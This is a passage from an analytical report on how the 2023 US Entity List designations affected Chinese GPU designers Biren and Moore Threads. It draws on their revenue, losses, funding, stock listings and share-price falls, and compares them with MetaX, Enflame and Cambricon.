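Biren's management expected any export licence application for these assets to fail, so it wrote off their full value. The software and equipment remained usable, but Biren might not be able to get them maintained or repaired, and the suppliers might never return the raw materials. Biren later updated its products so that they no longer needed these assets.

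Biren called this approach conservative, so the charge may overstate its losses on the assets themselves. But it excludes the sales Biren missed and the cost of redesigning its products, which may have been larger. Biren also wrote down a licensed chip design by 40.3 million yuan that year, citing a change of business strategy.

### Revenue, losses and research spending

Biren's revenue grew from almost nothing in 2022 to more than a billion yuan in 2025. The figures below come from its prospectus, *2025 Annual Report* (2026) and *Interim Results Announcement* (2026).

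| Biren, million yuan | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–June 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.5 | 62.0 | 336.8 | 1,034.6 | 58.9 | 1,235.5 |
| Net loss | 1,474 | 1,744 | 1,538 | 16,493 | 1,601 | 377 |
| Adjusted loss | 1,038 | 1,051 | 767 | 874 | 552 | 337 |
| Research spending | 1,018 | 886 | 827 | 1,476 | 572 | 804 |

Most of Biren's huge net loss in 2025 came from a 15.5 billion yuan accounting charge. Early investors had the right to make Biren buy back their shares. Accounting rules treat such a right as a debt, and the charge reflects changes in the value of that debt. The debt disappeared when Biren's shares began trading in January 2026, without the company paying out any cash. The adjusted loss excludes this charge, share-based pay and the costs of the share offering, so it is a better measure of how the business performed.

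Moore Threads was already earning more than Biren in 2022. Its figures come from Stock Analysis' *Moore Threads Technology Co., Ltd. (SHA:688795)*, the company's annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), and Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). The net loss for the first half of 2026 comes from The Bamboo Works, a site that covers Chinese companies. The figures for the first half of 2025 are calculated from the growth rates reported a year later.

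| Moore Threads, million yuan | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–June 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 46 | 124 | 438 | 1,506 | 702 | 1,736 |
| Operating loss | 1,836 | 1,672 | 1,444 | 1,032 | – | – |
| Net loss | – | – | 1,618 | 1,001 | 271 | 12 |
| Research spending | 1,116 | 1,334 | 1,359 | 1,305 | 557 | 769 |

Moore Threads reported a net profit of 29 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, but a loss of 54 million yuan excluding one-off items. It also won a 660 million yuan order for one of its computing clusters that quarter, so a single customer can greatly affect its results.

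Biren also relied on a few customers. One provided 86% of its revenue in 2023, and five provided 90% in 2024. Its revenue grew almost 2,000% year on year in the first half of 2026, but only roughly 27% from the second half of 2025, when it was about 976 million yuan. Moore Threads' revenue more than doubled between those two half-years.

### Jobs and new chips

Despite the job cuts that Zhang Jianzhong announced in November 2023, Moore Threads' research spending rose slightly in 2024.

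Biren laid off staff to reduce costs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Blacklisted Chinese GPU developer secures $280 million in funding*. Its accounts are consistent with layoffs, as spending on research staff fell about 10%, from 625 million yuan in 2023 to 564 million in 2024. However, lower pay could also explain the drop, and Biren attributed a similar fall in sales staff costs to changes in their pay. It was hiring again by 2025, when its workforce grew from about 790 in the middle of the year to 842 at the end.

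Biren seems to have had a slow year for new chips in 2023, but mostly before the listing. Its spending on outside design and development fell from 113 million yuan in 2022 to 29 million in 2023. The company attributed this mainly to lower costs for tape-outs, in which a designer sends a finished design to a foundry to have the first chips made. The listing came in mid-October, so it could have affected less than three months of that year. TSMC's suspension of work for Biren in October 2022 fits the timing better. The spending recovered to 117 million yuan in 2024 and reached 147 million in the first half of 2025, mostly for new products such as the BR166.

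Biren's next-generation chips, the BR20X series, were due to go on sale in 2026. In November 2026, a market rumour circulated that the design had fallen short and might need another tape-out. A Biren representative told 财经杂志 that work was ahead of expectations, that the chip had matched Nvidia's H200 in tests, and that several customers were trying out samples. If customers were still testing samples in late November, Biren had little time left to start selling the chip in volume that year.

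### Private and state-linked money

Biren received 280 million yuan from investors in 2022, 50 million in 2023 and nothing in 2024. The decline began before the listing, though the listing may have deterred investors. Including money from other sources, Biren's financing activities brought in 812 million yuan in 2023 and 217 million in 2024. Investors then put in 2.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 and another 1.9 billion that July and August.

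Some of the money came from the state. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that more than a year after the listing, investors backed by the Guangzhou city government put 2 billion yuan into Biren. Biren's accounts show no investor contribution of that size before the first half of 2025, so the money may have arrived only then, or earlier in another form such as a loan. Biren also received government subsidies of 70 million yuan in 2023, 58 million in 2024 and 100 million in the first half of 2025, when they equalled less than a fifth of its research spending.

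The investors named in Moore Threads' prospectus include funds linked to the state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile and to Zhongguancun Science City, a Beijing technology district, as well as private investors such as Tencent and Sequoia. Moore Threads had already raised four rounds of funding before the listing, so state-linked shareholders are not in themselves evidence of a rescue.

### The stock-market listings

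The Entity List does not prohibit buying shares in the companies on it, and Moore Threads and Biren both later raised far more on the stock market than Biren had written off.

Moore Threads raised about 8 billion yuan, more than five times its 2025 revenue, by selling 70 million shares in Shanghai at 114.28 yuan each. The price rose 425% on the first day of trading, 5 December 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese GPU Maker Biren Seeks Up to USD630 Million*. By August 2026 the company was planning a second listing in Hong Kong.

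Biren then listed in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026 at HK$19.60 a share. The Standard reported in *Biren's Hong Kong IPO retail tranche oversubscribed nearly 1,900 times* that small investors' part of the offering was oversubscribed 1,894 times. In July Biren sold another 153 million shares for about HK$7.04 billion after costs. It still had about HK$4.28 billion from the first offering, but it told investors that it had new needs, including larger supply commitments for its next products, according to The Standard.

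Those commitments tie up a lot of cash. Biren Technology reported 1.53 billion yuan of prepayments for inventory and services in June 2026, more than three times the amount six months earlier. It also held 1.21 billion yuan of inventory. Moore Threads has built up large prepayments too. The companies pay early because supply is scarce. This barely shows in their reported losses, but a company without access to the stock market would have struggled to afford it.

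### The share-price falls of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, nine days after BIS tightened its foundry controls, Biren's shares fell 24.7% to HK$13.04, well below their offer price. Moore Threads' shares fell 6.7% to 265 yuan, still more than twice their offer price. By then, Biren's shares had fallen 82% from their peak and Moore Threads' had fallen 72%.

The new rule can't explain all of this. Biren's shares peaked at HK$70.75 in June and had already dropped to HK$38.98 when The Bamboo Works reported on the company in August, even after rising 7% on news of a smaller loss. Biren also fell more than Iluvatar CoreX on 25 November, which is odd if investors were worried only about foreign foundries. Iluvatar CoreX, which fell 18.5%, could still use them, while Biren says it has bought nothing under US export rules since 2023.

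The investor Miao Tianyi told 财经杂志 that share prices also fell because investors had begun to doubt that computing power would stay scarce, and because Biren had repeatedly sold new shares at a discount, which made institutions wary of further dilution. Miao added that Hong Kong shares are more volatile. A broker's analyst told the magazine that the market had overreacted by pricing in the worst case. The falls are therefore weak evidence about the rule's effect on either business, and even weaker evidence about the effect of the 2023 listing.

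### Less supply, more demand

The revenue figures don't establish that the listing did little harm, or that it helped. On the day of the listing, BIS also tightened its limits on what Nvidia could sell to the two companies' customers, so a comparison of sales before and after that day can't separate the loss of supply from the gain in demand. There is also little earlier revenue to compare with, as Biren's was half a million yuan in 2022 and Moore Threads' was 46 million.

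The demand effect could be very large. Nvidia had 76% of the Chinese market for these chips, according to Yicai Global, citing Biren's prospectus. The prospectus also included a forecast that the market would be worth $50.4 billion in 2025. On that forecast, one percentage point of the market is worth about $500 million, or roughly 3.5 billion yuan. Moore Threads and Biren had combined sales of about 2.5 billion yuan in 2025. Their sales could therefore have multiplied if Nvidia had lost just a small part of its share to them, even if the listing was holding them back.

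Other factors also contributed to the companies' growth. The same forecast implies that the whole market grew by about two-thirds in 2025, as Chinese companies spent more on AI. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reported that Moore Threads credited its growth in 2026 to AI demand and sales of its computing clusters. Yang Delong, an economist at a Shenzhen fund company, told the newspaper that Chinese firms were increasingly turning to domestic suppliers. Both companies also had new products to sell, which they had begun developing before the listing.

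US limits tightened again in November 2026, when Nvidia suspended some shipments to China, according to The News International's *US rules target Chinese AI firms with risk of 30% downturn* (2026). Moore Threads and Biren may not gain much from this. In Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026), the brokerage Orient Securities expected leading AI developers to adopt chips from Huawei and Alibaba faster. The shares that rose in the days before 1 December were largely those of packaging firms, equipment makers and Huawei's suppliers. Extra demand helps a chip designer only if it can get enough chips made, and the listing affects the two companies' ability to do so.

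Both companies probably lost some sales and faced higher costs because of the listing, while the wider US controls probably gave them customers they would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia. The size of either effect is unknown.

### The comparison with MetaX

One way to isolate the effect of the Entity List designations is to compare Moore Threads and Biren with MetaX, a Shanghai GPU designer that sells to the same market and that the Bureau of Industry and Security did not name in October 2023. MetaX went public in Shanghai on 17 December 2025, twelve days after Moore Threads, and raised 4.2 billion yuan. Its shares rose 693% on the first day. Of two other Chinese designers, Miao counts Cambricon among the companies already on the Entity List and Enflame among those it had not restricted.

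| Company | On the Entity List | Period in 2026 | Revenue, million yuan | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | Yes | January–March | 738 | 155% |
| MetaX | Not named in October 2023 | January–March | 562 | 75% |
| Enflame | No | January–March | – | 1,475% |
| Moore Threads | Yes | January–June | 1,736 | 147% |
| Biren | Yes | January–June | 1,236 | 1,998% |
| Cambricon | Yes | January–June | 5,996 | 108% |

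In the first quarter of 2026, Moore Threads had more revenue than MetaX and grew twice as fast. It also made a small profit, while MetaX lost 99 million yuan. Cambricon, which is also on the Entity List, made a net profit of 2.3 billion yuan in six months. So being on the list does not prevent a Chinese chip designer from growing quickly or making money, at least while Nvidia's sales to China are restricted.

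The comparison can't show that the listing was harmless, because Moore Threads might have grown even faster without it. The two companies that were not added to the Entity List in October 2023 grew at such different rates, 75% and 1,475%, that ordinary differences in products, orders and starting points could easily hide a large effect. BIS also did not choose its targets at random. If it picked the designers that looked most capable, they would probably have outgrown their rivals anyway.

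MetaX also faced US pressure, since the general chip rules applied to it from the start. Miao says it committed early to a domestic 12-nanometre production line and depends little on foreign foundries. If MetaX did this partly because it feared being added to the Entity List next, then the threat changed its business too, and it is a poor guide to how Moore Threads and Biren would have developed had they not been listed.
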